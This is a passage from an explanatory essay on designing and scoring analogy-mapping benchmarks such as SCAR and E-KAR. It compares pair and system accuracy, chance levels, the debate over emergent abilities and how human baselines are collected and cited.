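People also differ over how good a set of pairs is. Barakat and Kochmar had seven graduate students rate 45 analogies on three questions, one of which was whether the correspondences were valid. Agreement was lowest on that question, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.342 (0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement). The analogies came from language models and the students used a three-point scale, so the figure doesn't carry over directly to SCAR. But it is far below the 0.93 for SCAR's explanations, which is a good reason not to treat that 0.93 as evidence about the pairs.

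### A disputed exam question

The E-KAR item about tea shows how experts can disagree with an official answer without anyone being careless. The question is which option is most like tea, teapot and teacup. The E-KAR project page gives four options:

- passenger, bus, taxi
- magazine, bookshelf, reading room
- talents, school, enterprise
- textbooks, bookstore, printing factory

The official answer is talents, school and enterprise, while Jacob and colleagues thought it was passengers, bus and taxi. Chen and colleagues accept that every option may be related to the question and say the challenge is to find the closest one. The textbook option, for example, has nearly the right relations but in the wrong order, because books go from the factory to the shop. It helps to list the relations separately for the two serious candidates.

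| Relation in the tea example | Passengers, bus, taxi | Talents, school, enterprise |
|---|---|---|
| Both places hold the first item | Yes | Yes, loosely speaking |
| The two places are of the same kind | Vehicles | Organisations |
| The first place is bigger than the second | Yes | Not in general |
| The item goes from the first place to the second | Sometimes, and also the other way | Usually |

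Jacob and colleagues relied on holding and size. Chen and colleagues relied on the movement from pot to cup. They rejected the bus and taxi because passengers can transfer between them in either direction.

Gentner's theory somewhat favours the official answer, because its systematicity principle favours connected relations. Brewing and pouring are steps in one process that connects the pot to the cup, whereas "holds tea" and "is bigger than" are separate facts. However, one official reason for rejecting the taxi is that passengers don't need to take one after a bus, but graduates don't need to join a company either. Three researchers on analogy got this item wrong by following real shared relations, so it probably tests, in part, whether the solver can guess what the examiner had in mind.

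E-KAR's quality checks started from the exam's official answers. As with SCAR, people checked whether the reasons for those answers were sound, but not whether a different answer had equally good reasons. Paid writers explained every question and option, and a second team checked the explanations until 90% in a batch were acceptable. Chen and colleagues then inspected half of each batch, sent it back until 95% passed, and finally went over every explanation themselves.

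### Choices for the test-maker

Longer lists are harder to guess and need not be more ambiguous. People agreed with Turney's key on about 83% of the pairs in problems with five or six terms and on 89% in problems with seven or more, though this compares only five problems with fifteen on different subjects. Length is limited mainly by the supply of good pairs. Jacob and colleagues' experts failed to agree on even one additional pair for four of their 40 analogies, and a writer who has to fill seven places may resort to a weak pair such as food size and concentration. It is better to let the length vary and stop when the good pairs run out.

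How many domains to include depends on what the score is for. SCAR's 13 domains form 91 pairs, counting each domain paired with itself, so it has an average of only about four analogies per pair. In Yuan and colleagues' breakdown of GPT-4's results by pair, many scores are 0%, 50% or 100%, as one would expect from so few items. A broad set is fine for one overall average, but comparing domains requires fewer domains with more analogies in each. A broad set also requires more expertise. Engineering is one of the most common domains in SCAR, but none of the five students was an engineer.

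Metaphors need less specialised knowledge, and Turney's participants agreed with his key more often on them (91%) than on the scientific problems (85%). However, Czinczoll and colleagues note that their metaphors come from English literature and culture, and that some, such as the governor as the father of a household, contain outdated gender roles.

Randomly shuffling one list is enough to hide the answer. In the camera prompt that Yuan and colleagues print, the camera's parts are in the order of the key, and only the eye's parts are shuffled. Shuffling both lists also helps because solvers may take more care with the first item on a list than with the last. Turney's program randomized the order of the terms within each problem, and of the problems themselves, separately for each participant. A tester comparing people with models should do this for both groups, so that one unlucky order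 doesn't affect every answer from either group.

A harder decision is whether to list only nouns. Jacob and colleagues argue that verbs and adjectives reveal which terms pair up. One of Turney's problems compares a projectile with a planet, and each list has a single adjective, "parabolic" and "elliptical", so the two have to go together. The adjectives also help with the nouns, because a trajectory can be parabolic but an earth or a gravity can't. Turney deliberately gave both members of every pair the same part of speech, which makes the hint stronger. In the sound and light problem, matching terms by part of speech alone cuts the 5,040 possible mappings to 48.

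A second argument for using nouns, which Jacob and colleagues don't make, is that verbs and adjectives seem to make it harder to agree on an answer, even though they help narrow down the options. Only ten of Turney's 140 pairs got less than 60% agreement, and seven of those were verbs or adjectives, such as "crashing" with "vibrating" and "hot" with "living", although about half of all the terms are nouns. Verbs also tend to name the relations that the solver is supposed to supply, as "revolves" does in the solar system problem. However, some analogies don't have enough nouns. When Jacob and colleagues removed the other words from Turney's problems, they had to leave out one problem because it had only one noun left.

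Even a careful writer will produce some items with more than one good answer, and the key needs to record each of those answers. Czinczoll and colleagues accept any of several listed words for some answers, which works when the solver fills in one blank. In a matching task, each alternative has to be a complete mapping. For example, if ice can go with tree and fog with grass, or the other way round, a key that listed both partners for each word would also accept an answer that matched both ice and fog with tree. Turney suggested adding synonyms to the lists in future problems, which would create alternatives on purpose and make it essential to record them.

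To find alternative answers, the test-maker can have several people solve each problem without seeing the key, as Turney did, and look closely at every pair that many of them missed. Someone who knows the subject should then decide each case, because a vote doesn't show whether people lacked a fact, as with low and red, or found a second good answer, as with cheap and efficient. If there is a second good answer, the test-maker can add it to the key, remove the ambiguous part or drop the problem. All of this has to happen before any model takes the test, because a researcher who adds alternatives after reading one model's answers will notice that model's good answers and miss those of people and models whose answers nobody read as closely.

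## Scoring a mapping: pair accuracy, system accuracy and chance

Once the answer key is settled, the tester has to choose between pair accuracy and system accuracy, which can give very different scores for the same answers. The tester also has to know what a solver would score by guessing.

### Two ways of counting

Pair accuracy is the share of single pairs that agree with the answer key. System accuracy is the share of analogies in which every pair is correct. If the key for an analogy has n pairs and the solver gets c of them right, then:

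pair score = c / n

system score = 1 if c = n, otherwise 0

System accuracy is the average of the system scores over the whole test. For pair accuracy there are two possible averages:

pooled = all correct pairs in the test / all pairs in the test

averaged by analogy = sum of the pair scores / number of analogies

The pooled score and the average by analogy can differ when the analogies vary in length. Suppose a solver gets all of a three-part analogy right and half of a six-part one. The pooled score is 6/9, or 67%, and the average by analogy is 75%, because pooling gives the longer analogy more weight.

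Turney calculated accuracy for each problem and then averaged across problems, which gave 91.5%. His program got 12 of 140 pairs wrong, so pooling the pairs from all problems would have given 91.4%. Yuan and colleagues define system accuracy for SCAR but give no formula for pair accuracy, which they call concept accuracy. Their figure for GPT-4 without hints, 73.28%, can't be a pooled share of SCAR's 1,615 pairs, since 1,183 correct pairs make 73.25% and 1,184 make 73.31%. They probably calculated accuracy for each analogy and then averaged across analogies.

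In the analogy between a camera and an eye, a solver might mistakenly pair the diaphragm with the pupil and the aperture with the iris, but get the other three pairs right. That solver's pair accuracy is 3/5, or 60%, and their system accuracy is 0. A solver who got all five pairs wrong would also have a system accuracy of 0, although the first solver understands more of the analogy.

### Why errors come in twos

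That solver made two errors by exchanging two partners, and it couldn't have made just one. Suppose n − 1 of the n pairs in a complete one-to-one mapping are correct. One part is then left on each side, and because the answer key is also one-to-one, those two parts must be partners in the key. The solver can only pair them with each other, so the last pair is correct too. A complete mapping therefore has either no errors or at least two.

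The 120 ways of pairing the camera with the eye show which scores are possible:

| Correct pairs | Pair accuracy | Number of pairings |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 100% | 1 |
| 4 | 80% | 0 |
| 3 | 60% | 10 |
| 2 | 40% | 20 |
| 1 | 20% | 45 |
| 0 | 0% | 44 |

People's answers follow the same rule. Turney's 22 participants made 440 attempts at his problems. They got 290 completely right and made two errors in 106, three in 21 and four or more in 23. No attempt had exactly one error. In about 70% of the incorrect attempts, participants had only swapped two partners.

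### Answers that break the rules

An answer can contain just one error if it isn't a complete one-to-one mapping. A model might list four correct pairs and leave out the black paint, or it might match the pupil to both the diaphragm and the aperture and leave out the iris. Either answer gets four of the five pairs right and has a system accuracy of 0, but the tester needs rules for how omitted and repeated items affect pair accuracy.

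The denominator should stay the number of pairs in the key, so that an omission counts as an error. Otherwise a solver could score 100% by answering only the pair it was sure of. If an answer gives the same camera part two different partners, that part should count as wrong, because a solver could otherwise get everything right by listing all 25 possible pairs.

Using the same eye part twice is less of a problem. A solver who can't decide whether the diaphragm or the aperture goes with the pupil gets one pair right by writing "pupil" for both. If the solver commits to a guess instead, it gets both pairs right half the time and neither the other half, which also averages one. The tester can therefore mark each camera part separately without rewarding repeated answers.

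Answers that the program can't read should score 0, and the tester should report how many there were. Jacob and colleagues found that the answer format affected GPT-3.5's score on their 36 extended problems. It solved 44% when it had to write the mapping as two strings of words separated by colons and 58% when it could write each pair with an arrow. Some of its answers weren't valid mappings.

Leaving out unreadable answers instead of counting them as wrong inflates a model's score. Some of SCAR's figures suggest that this happened on a small scale. With 400 analogies, every system accuracy has to be a multiple of 0.25%, but Yuan and colleagues report 36.18% for one version of InstructGPT and 57.39% for one of ChatGPT's runs. These figures match 144 out of 398 and 229 out of 399. Dropping one or two answers changes almost nothing, but the same practice would inflate the score of a model that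 often fails to follow the format.

### Chance levels

A solver who pairs n parts at random picks one of n! mappings, where n! is n × (n − 1) × … × 1. Only one matches the key, so chance system accuracy is 1/n!. Each part is equally likely to get any of the n partners, so chance pair accuracy is 1/n. A random solver gets one pair right on average, however long the lists are. The table of 120 pairings shows this for lists of five.

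| Parts on each side | Chance of a perfect mapping | Chance for a single pair |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 16.7% | 33.3% |
| 4 | 4.2% | 25% |
| 5 | 0.8% | 20% |
| 7 | 0.02% | 14.3% |

Scores far below chance usually come from a problem with the output. Alpaca, a small model that Yuan and colleagues tested, got 4.58% of SCAR's pairs right when given no example. Random pairing would get about a quarter right, so Alpaca probably failed to return complete mappings most of the time. Its score is very weak evidence of whether it can map an analogy.

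A test's chance level is the average of its analogies' chance levels, which can differ from the chance level of an analogy of average length. If half of the analogies have three parts and half have five, the test's chance level is (16.7% + 0.8%) / 2, or 8.8%. An analogy with four parts, the average length, has a chance level of only 4.2%. The test's level is higher because short analogies are much easier to guess. Jacob and colleagues' extended problems have an average of 3.3 parts and a chance level of 13.1%. A set with 26 three-part problems, nine with four parts and one with five would have these figures.

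Yuan and colleagues don't give a chance level for SCAR, and 4.2%, the level for an analogy with four pairs, would be too low because SCAR's analogies vary in length. The number of word analogies that SCAR yields implies a standard deviation of about 1.9 around its average of four pairs. A test in which half of the analogies had two pairs and half had six would have nearly the same average and spread, and its chance level for system accuracy would be 25%. SCAR's true level is probably well below that, but calculating it would require a count of its analogies by length.

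Chance also depends on whether a solver may leave parts unpaired, as Jacob and colleagues' program FAME may. For lists of n and m parts, with n no larger than m, they count the possible answers like this:

number of answers = sum over i from 0 to n of [C(n, i) × m! / (m − i)!] − n × m

Here i is the number of pairs in the answer, C(n, i) is the number of ways to choose which i parts of the shorter list get a partner, and m! / (m − i)! is the number of ways to assign their partners. The formula subtracts n × m because FAME never returns a mapping with only one pair. For two parts on each side, the sum is 1 + 4 + 2 = 7, and subtracting 4 leaves the two complete mappings and the empty one. With three possible answers, the chance level drops from 50% to 33.3%.

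Jacob and colleagues apply the formula inconsistently. Their count for seven parts, 130,922, omits the subtraction and should be 130,873. Their chance level of 2.2% for the extended problems seems to have the same error, and would be about 3% with the subtraction.

In the two-by-two problems, both parts always have a partner, so a solver who knows this would never return an empty mapping and would guess correctly half of the time. The 50% level, which Jacob and colleagues use in their summary, is therefore the fairer comparison. The larger count is appropriate only when the lists contain parts without a partner.

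### What the two scores show together

On the English version of SCAR, GPT-4 got 73.28% of the pairs and 58.50% of the systems right, where a system counts as right only if every pair in it is right. If each pair in a four-part analogy had a 73.28% chance of being correct, independently of the others, GPT-4 would have got 0.7328⁴, or about 29%, of the analogies entirely right. It got about twice as many right, so its errors cluster in the same analogies.

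Much of this clustering follows from the one-to-one rule, which means that a failed four-part mapping has at least two of its four pairs wrong. GPT-4 got 26.72% of all pairs wrong, so those errors can be spread over at most 53.4% of the analogies. System accuracy therefore can't be lower than 46.6%, and a complete set of four-part mappings could never produce the 29%.

A better baseline assumes that the solver makes errors by swapping two parts. Suppose a four-part analogy consists of two couples of easily confused parts, like the diaphragm and the aperture, and the solver independently gets each couple right with a probability of 73.28%. It then maps 0.7328², or 53.7%, of the analogies without error. If half of the analogies had one such couple and half had three, it would map 56.3% without error. GPT-4's 58.5% is only slightly higher, so there is little evidence that it tends to get an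 analogy either entirely right or entirely wrong.

The two scores can also be combined into one number that describes the failures. Perfect mappings contain no errors, so all of the wrong pairs are in the failed analogies:

share of pairs wrong in failed analogies = (1 − pair accuracy) / (1 − system accuracy)

This is exact if pair accuracy is an average by analogy.

| Test and solver | Pair accuracy | System accuracy | Pairs wrong in failed analogies |
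|---|---|---|---|
| SCAR in English, GPT-4 | 73.3% | 58.5% | 64% |
| SCAR in English, people | 85.9% | 83.4% | 85% |
| SCAR in Chinese, people | 88.5% | 86.4% | 85% |
| Turney's twenty problems, people | 87.6% | 65.9% | 36% |
| Turney's twenty problems, his program | 91.5% | 75.0% | 34% |

The errors on the twenty problems look like exchanges of two parts. With seven parts, one exchange makes 2/7, or 29%, of the pairs wrong, and the observed shares are only a little higher. GPT-4's 64% on SCAR is also fairly close to the 50% minimum for four parts.

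When the two graduate students who took the SCAR test failed an analogy, they got about 85% of its pairs wrong on average, which is slightly worse than random pairing at the usual lengths. A random solver who fails an analogy gets 80% of the pairs wrong if it has three parts, 78% if it has four and 81% if it has five. The human figure is strange because people who understand part of an analogy should do much better than chance. The figure is also 85% for the Chinese version, so a misprint in a single number is unlikely to be the cause.

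There are several possible explanations. SCAR may contain many two-part analogies, where any failure makes both pairs wrong. The students may have skipped analogies they didn't know, which would make all of the pairs in them wrong. They may also have misunderstood some systems so badly that they mapped every part incorrectly. Or the human score may be pooled, unlike GPT-4's, in which case failures on a few long analogies would push the share up. The score fits a pooled count, since 1,388 out of 1,615 is 85.94%. The published figures are compatible with all of these explanations.

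### How the choice of score changes a verdict

Turney reports 91.5% for his program, while Jacob and colleagues, who compared FAME with it, report 75%. Both figures are correct, because Turney's is pair accuracy and theirs is system accuracy, the share of problems solved without an error (15 of 20).

FAME's system accuracy was 84.2%, which is comparable with the 75% for Turney's program but not with the 91.5%. FAME was tested on the shorter, noun-only lists, where it solved 16 of 19 problems. Without the problem that Jacob and colleagues dropped, Turney's program would have solved 14 or 15 of 19. A difference of one or two problems is too small to rank the programs.

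The size of the gap between people and a machine also depends on which score is used, as with GPT-4 on SCAR. Similarly, Turney's program beat his colleagues by four points on pairs and nine on whole mappings.

The two scores can rank solvers in opposite orders. A solver who swaps two parts in every seven-part problem has a pair accuracy of 71% and a system accuracy of 0. A solver who gets half of the problems completely right and guesses on the rest has a pair accuracy of about 57% and a system accuracy of about 50%. A small reversal of this kind occurred in SCAR. When Yuan and colleagues gave GPT-4 a worked example, its pair accuracy fell from 73.28% to 71.66%, while its system accuracy rose from 58.50% to 59.25%.

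Comparisons between papers therefore need care. Barakat and Kochmar measured system accuracy on SCAR in English and cited 86% as the human system accuracy from 2023, but the human figure for English was 83%. The 86% matches people's pair accuracy in English, their system accuracy in Chinese and the average of all four human scores. The best of the twelve newer models scored 78%, about five points below people rather than eight.

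Which score is better depends on the question. System accuracy fits the theory more closely, because structure-mapping treats a mapping as a connected set of pairs, and a student who confuses two parts of the eye may draw wrong conclusions from the analogy. Pair accuracy uses more of the information in the answers and has a finer scale on small tests, since with twenty problems system accuracy can only change in steps of five percentage points. Publishing both scores, along with the number of invalid answers, lets readers make either comparison.

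### Why steady progress can look sudden

System accuracy gives no credit for partly correct answers, so it can make progress look faster or slower than it is. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) defines an ability as emergent if it is absent in smaller models but present in larger ones, and so could not be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller ones. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* that many of these apparent jumps in ability come from the choice of score.

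Their argument starts with a model that gets each token (a word, part of a word or digit) of an answer right with probability p. If the score requires all L tokens to be correct, then:

probability of a correct answer ≈ p^L

For a five-token answer, raising p, the accuracy on each token, from 50% to 70% raises the score from 3% to 17%, but raising p by the same amount again, to 90%, raises the score to 59%. Schaeffer and colleagues acknowledge that errors on different tokens aren't independent, but they found that the approximation resembles the published jumps.

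"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested the effect of the scoring method on OpenAI's GPT-3 models, using sums of four-digit numbers and products of two-digit numbers. When only exact answers counted, the ability seemed to appear suddenly in the larger models. When the same outputs were scored by how many tokens would have to change to make the answer correct, performance improved smoothly with model size. With more test questions, even the small models scored above chance on exact answers. The original tests had been too small to detect such low scores. On BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models, more than 92% of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under one of two scores, exact match or right-or-wrong marking of multiple-choice questions.

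The effect also occurs for mappings, but it is weaker because errors come in twos. If the solver's only mistakes are swaps within couples of confusable parts, and it gets each couple right with probability p, then pair accuracy is p and system accuracy is p^(n/2). The table shows how system accuracy changes as pair accuracy rises in equal steps.

| Pair accuracy | System accuracy, four parts | System accuracy, eight parts |
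|---|---|---|
| 50% | 25% | 6% |
| 60% | 36% | 13% |
| 70% | 49% | 24% |
| 80% | 64% | 41% |
| 90% | 81% | 66% |

For analogies with four parts, the average in SCAR, system accuracy rises almost steadily with pair accuracy. With eight parts, the first step in pair accuracy adds only seven points to system accuracy, while the last adds 25. A jump in system accuracy on long lists of parts is therefore weak evidence that a model has suddenly learned to map.

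Du, Zeng and colleagues (2024) question whether the choice of score explains the jumps. For *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective*, they trained more than 30 models and tracked their pre-training loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts its training text. On two sets of multiple-choice exam questions, the models stayed at chance until the loss fell to about 2.2, and then improved. The researchers found the same threshold when they measured the probability that a model gave to the correct option, which can rise gradually. The Brier score, which measures the error in the predicted probabilities, also improved before the threshold, but they don't consider that a sure sign of progress on the task.

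Du and colleagues' result doesn't contradict the arithmetic for mappings, because they tested the gradual scores only on questions with a single answer, where no parts multiply together. Their models beat chance only after reaching a certain level, and something similar could be true of analogies. Even then, system accuracy would make later progress on long lists look faster than it is. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) points out that Schaeffer and colleagues object only to inferring from all-or-nothing scores that progress is unpredictable, not to using the scores. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still describes the suddenness as contested.

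Checking for such distortions on SCAR would require pair accuracies for the newer models, but Barakat and Kochmar give only system accuracies. If every analogy had four parts, the best model's system accuracy of 78% could correspond to any pair accuracy from 78%, if it got every pair wrong in the analogies it failed, to 89%, if it only swapped two parts in each. The human figure of 86% is within that range, so the model may already have matched people on single pairs while trailing them on whole analogies.

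## Measuring how well people do

Three groups of researchers have asked people to pair up the parts in two lists and published human scores of 87.6%, 83.4% and 70.2%. The best of the newer models completed 78% of SCAR's analogies without an error, so it would look better or worse than people depending on which human score is used. However, the human scores come from different problems, different kinds of people and two scoring methods.

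### Three baselines

Yuan and colleagues had two graduate students, one from the liberal arts and one from the sciences, take the SCAR test, and averaged their scores. The students got 83.37% of the analogies entirely right in English and 86.36% in Chinese. The paper doesn't give the students' separate scores, their instructions, their pay or the number of analogies each answered. The English score is consistent with both students answering all 400 analogies, since 667 correct answers out of 800 make 83.375%. The Chinese score doesn't quite match, since 690 correct answers would make 86.25% and 691 would make 86.375%, so at least one student may have skipped a few analogies or answered only a sample.

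Turney ran his twenty problems on a web server at his institute, which belongs to Canada's National Research Council. His colleagues worked anonymously in their offices and picked each partner from a drop-down menu. The site rejected answers with repeated or missing items, so every answer he analysed was a complete mapping. Participants could use a dictionary. The instructions offered no payment but explained that the answers would be the standard for judging a computer program. Of the 39 people who started, 22 finished, and they agreed with his answer key on 87.6% of the pairs.

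Jacob and colleagues recruited 304 people through social media to compare with their program FAME. About three quarters of them gave their age as 18 to 35. Their reward was a chance to win one of three $30 vouchers, worth about 30 cents per person on average. Each participant solved ten problems with three to five parts on each side. Participants saw a worked example comparing a car with a boat, could use Wikipedia or any other resource, and were told that "there is not necessarily a correct answer". On average, they mapped every pair correctly in 70.2% of problems.

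| | Yuan and colleagues | Turney | Jacob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 2 graduate students | 22 colleagues | 304 social media users |
| Reward | Not reported | None mentioned | Draw for three $30 vouchers |
| Problems in the test | 400 | 20 | 10 |
| Average parts per side | 4.0 | 7.0 | 3.6 |
| Pair accuracy | 85.9% (English) | 87.6% | At most 83% |
| System accuracy | 83.4% (English) | 65.9% | 70.2% |

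Two of the figures in the last two rows are not in the papers. The 65.9% comes from adding up Turney's counts of perfect answers, as in the previous section. The 83% is an upper limit, calculated from the share of people who failed each of the ten problems by assuming that each wrong mapping contained only two wrong pairs, the fewest possible.

### Why the scores differ

Most of the apparent gap between 87.6% and 70.2% comes from how the answers were counted. Turney's colleagues did slightly worse than the social media users on whole mappings but at least four percentage points better on single pairs. Their lists were also about twice as long, which gave them more chances to get part of a mapping wrong.

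Length alone doesn't explain much, though. In the study by Jacob and colleagues, the only five-part problem had by far the lowest score, 35.5%, but people solved 83% of the four-part problems and only 67% of the three-part ones.

The five-part problem was probably hard because of its content. It compares water with heat, and the answer key pairs pressure with temperature, bucket with kettle, pipe with iron and rain with sun. About 15% of the participants matched water with temperature and pressure with heat. Jacob and colleagues suggest they did so because people associate water with temperature. This error accounts for less than a quarter of the failures. Some of the others may be due to "iron", which here means a metal that conducts heat but could also be read as the household appliance.

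Three of the ten problems closely resemble ones Turney used, so the two groups can be compared on similar material, scored the same way. The table shows the share of people who got the whole mapping right.

| Analogy | Turney's participants | Participants of Jacob and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Water and heat | 63.6% (8 parts) | 35.5% (5 parts) |
| Waves and sounds | 40.9% (8 parts) | 65.1% (4 parts) |
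| Seeds and ideas | 68.2% (7 parts) | 64.5% (3 parts) |
| Average | 57.6% | 55.0% |

The averages are almost the same. With only 22 people in one group, each of its percentages could easily be off by 20 points, so the differences between individual rows mean little. The researchers' colleagues did about as well as the public on lists nearly twice as long, which suggests they were somewhat better at the task or took more care. But their lists also included verbs and adjectives, which can make the nouns easier to place.

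How well people map an analogy clearly depends on what they know about its subject. The scores of Turney's participants had a standard deviation of 10.8 points on the ten scientific problems and 5.8 points on the ten metaphors. One participant got 56% of the pairs right on science and 87% on metaphors, and another got 60% and 85%. Both understood how to map an analogy and had no trouble with the website, so they probably did worse on science because they didn't know enough about gas molecules or bacterial mutation.

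The effect of effort is harder to estimate, but the results of Jacob and colleagues limit how many people could have guessed throughout the test. In the last of their ten problems, people had to match morning, breakfast, start and coffee with evening, dinner, end and wine, and 95.1% did so correctly. Someone guessing at random would succeed about 4% of the time. So no more than about 5% of the participants can have guessed on every problem, and removing them would raise the average only from 70% to about 73%. Many people may still have tried on the easy problems and given up quickly on the hard ones, which a 30-cent reward would do little to prevent.

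People who quit a test can also affect its average score. If the 17 colleagues who left Turney's test early had all finished and scored as low as the weakest person who stayed, the average would have been 81% rather than 88%. Nobody knows how they would have done, and some may have quit for reasons unrelated to ability, such as having other work to do.

SCAR's system accuracy is the highest of the three and the hardest to interpret, because it depends on only two people. An average of 83% could come from two students who both scored 83%, or from one at 70% and one at 97%. The choice of two people can matter a lot. On Turney's scientific problems, the two weakest participants got an average of 58% of the pairs right, and the two strongest got 96%. Scores on SCAR's 400 analogies would vary less because luck evens out over a long test, but differences in knowledge would remain.

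The students may have been native speakers of Chinese, which would fit their higher score in that language. If so, their English score may underestimate how well native English speakers do. The students may also have taken one version after the other and remembered some of the answers.

### How 83% became 86%

Barakat and Kochmar cite 86% as people's system accuracy on SCAR, but the figure for English is 83.37%. The 86% would match three other human scores mentioned in the previous section.

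Barakat and Kochmar cite an accuracy of 62% for GPT-4, which helps to narrow this down. GPT-4 got 62.50% of the analogies entirely right in the Chinese version when given a worked example and background descriptions. The Chinese results would therefore explain both figures in the comparison, 62% and 86%, and they are the same kind of score that Barakat and Kochmar describe. This is an inference, since Barakat and Kochmar don't give the language. They cite the preprint of the SCAR paper, not the conference version. The figures here come from the October 2023 preprint, which Yuan and colleagues marked as accepted for the conference.

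Barakat and Kochmar ran all their experiments on English data, so they needed the English scores for comparison. The scores they cited instead make the best new model look further behind people than it is and understate the progress since 2023. Without hints, GPT-4 got 58.5% of the English analogies entirely right and the best new model got 78%, a gain of about 19 points rather than the 16 suggested by the cited scores. Barakat and Kochmar attribute part of the gain to their prompt rather than to better models.

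A human score can also lose its original meaning as researchers copy it from paper to paper. Yuan and colleagues compare GPT-4 with people on four-term analogies, including 374 SAT questions for which they give a human score of 57%. That number comes from Turney's earlier paper, *Similarity of Semantic Relations*. It is the average score of college-bound high school students on all verbal SAT questions, only some of which were analogies. Turney used it as an estimate for the 374 analogies by assuming they were about as hard as the other questions. He noted that analogies might be somewhat harder, which would make the true human score slightly lower. No group of people was tested on those 374 questions to produce the 57%, but the table in Yuan and colleagues' paper gives it the same label as the measured scores.

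Both errors were easy to make, and a reader of the later papers could not have noticed either one. A human score is safer to reuse if it is reported with the language, the group of people tested, and whether it counts pairs or whole analogies. A label such as "83% of whole analogies, English, two graduate students" is clumsy, but it is hard to mistake for a result for pairs in Chinese.

### What a human score can stand for

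None of the three baselines measures how well a typical person does, though people often read "human performance" that way. Staff at a computing research institute and graduate students are unusually well educated, and the social media users were mostly young. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a framework for comparing AI systems with people, proposes a large, demographically representative sample of adults who have at least finished upper secondary school. Such a sample would suit the everyday metaphors in Turney's test, but it would suit much of SCAR poorly. For example, many adults would fail the camera and eye problem simply because they had never heard of the choroid.

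*ARCANA* (2026), a benchmark of grid puzzles that rely on analogies, similarly warns that people who are good at analogies may still fail a puzzle based on a physical law because they don't know that law.

Another possible baseline is the performance of experts, which for a scientific analogy means people who know both systems well. Nobody is an expert in all 13 of SCAR's domains, so an expert baseline would require giving biology problems to biologists and engineering problems to engineers. The two students' 83% is the score of educated generalists, and experts would probably do better. Experts might also object more often to the answer key, as a biologist might to the pairing of oxygen and fuel.

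Researchers can also pool people's answers, which changes the figure a great deal. Turney's 22 participants produced three different human scores with the same set of answers:

- 65.9% if a mapping counts only when one person gets all of it right
- 87.6% if each person gets credit for single pairs
- 100% if the group answers together and the most popular mapping counts

Pooling answers works because people tend to make different mistakes. If most people know the right partner and the others disagree among themselves, the group's answer is right even though many of its members are wrong. If three people each get 87.6% of the pairs right and make their mistakes independently, at least two of them will be right on 95.8% of the pairs. The real gain would be smaller on an ambiguous problem, where people's mistakes aren't independent.

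A looser kind of pooling counts a problem as solved if a few people solve it. In *ARCANA*'s human study, 69% of all answers were correct, but 96% of the tasks were solved by at least two people. The 96% figure depends heavily on how many people try each task. If five people each had a 69% chance on every task, at least two would succeed about 97% of the time. The pooled figure is useful for showing that tasks are solvable, but it is a poor measure of what one person can do. A researcher comparing a model with a pooled group should also pool several answers from the model.

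A human score below 100% may partly reflect the choice of answer key rather than mistakes. Jacob and colleagues told people that there might be no correct answer, but counted every departure from their key as wrong. They attributed most of the disagreements to human error. Some surely were errors, as when people matched water with temperature, but people told to give the answer that makes the most sense to them will sometimes choose a different, reasonable pairing.

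The best individual scores show roughly how much an unclear key limits people. One of Turney's participants agreed with his key on 97.1% of all pairs and on every pair in the metaphors, so a careful person could match nearly all of it, perhaps with some luck on the two or three ambiguous pairs. SCAR can't be checked this way because the students' separate scores are missing. If both students missed the same analogies, the key is a likely cause, but if they missed different ones, the cause is more likely gaps in what each student knew.

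### How to collect a sound baseline

For scientific analogies, there are good reasons to test both a broad sample of adults and people who have studied the subject of each problem. A model can do better than the first group and worse than the second, and both results are worth knowing.

A random half of the broad sample could also receive the short background descriptions that researchers give to models. If this half scores higher, the other half mainly lacked knowledge about the systems. If both halves score low, the mapping itself is probably difficult, or the answer key is unclear.

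#### Number of people

Under the reporting guidelines in *Evaluation Cards* (2026), researchers should justify their sample size and state the smallest difference that their test could detect. A simple calculation gives the number of people needed for a given margin of error:

people needed = (1.96 × standard deviation / margin of error)²

The 1.96 is the usual multiplier for a 95% confidence interval. With the standard deviation of 10.8 points from Turney's scientific problems, a margin of five points requires 18 people, three points requires 50, and two points requires about 110. These figures are for pair accuracy. System accuracy varies more from person to person, so estimating it to the same margin requires more people.

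A tester could divide the 400 SCAR analogies at random into 20 sets of 20 and give each set to 20 different people, for a total of 400 participants and 8,000 answers. At a minute per analogy, the test would take about 133 hours of people's time, which would cost roughly $1,070 at the $8 an hour that Yuan and colleagues paid the students who wrote the analogies. Even if people's system accuracies had a standard deviation of 20 points, the margin of error for the overall score would be only about two points. Twenty answers per analogy are too few to rank the analogies by difficulty, but enough to identify the ones where most people reject the official answer.

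#### The same test for people and models

People and models should get the same instructions, worked example, information about the systems and answer format. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* recommends this, along with the same access to tools. Small differences are easy to overlook. For example, Turney's website rejected incomplete answers, whereas a model that leaves out a part usually loses marks. If people get a second chance to fix an invalid answer, the model should too. People also need to know whether the test has one right answer.

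Where the test conditions for people and models differ, researchers should describe the difference. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025) is a reporting standard for tests of AI systems on chemical and biological risks, but most of its rules for human baselines apply here too. Under these rules, developers report how many people took part, their qualifications, how they were recruited, what resources they could use, and how the human test differed from the AI test. If developers summarise the human scores with a different measure than the model's, they have to explain why.

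By this standard, the SCAR baseline leaves out nearly everything except the number of people and a little about their background. Such omissions are not unusual. *HumanVQA* (2026) audited 101 reports on benchmarks for models that work with images and text. Only 49 had a human baseline, and only one of those stated a time limit for the people.

A time limit matters on a matching task because someone with an hour and an encyclopedia can look up every part of the eye. Internet access has also become a bigger problem since the three studies, because participants at home can now paste both lists into a chatbot. The "human" score then partly measures a language model. Supervised testing is the safest way to prevent this. If that is too expensive, the tester can at least forbid outside help, record how long each answer takes and compare the remote group with a small supervised one.

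#### Attention checks

A few very easy problems can identify people who aren't trying. The morning and evening problem would work well, since nearly everyone solved it. Similarly, researchers using ConceptARC, a set of grid puzzles, excluded people who failed two or more minimal tasks or gave empty or nonsensical explanations for their solutions, according to IndiaAI's *Humans outperform AI in a reasoning test*.

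Researchers have to set the rule for excluding people before the test starts. Dropping people with low scores always raises the average, so a researcher who chose the rule afterwards could use it to inflate the result. It is better to base the rule on the easy problems alone, because someone who fails the hard ones may be trying but not know the answer. Reporting the average both with and without the excluded people lets readers see how much the exclusions changed it.

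#### Answers to single problems

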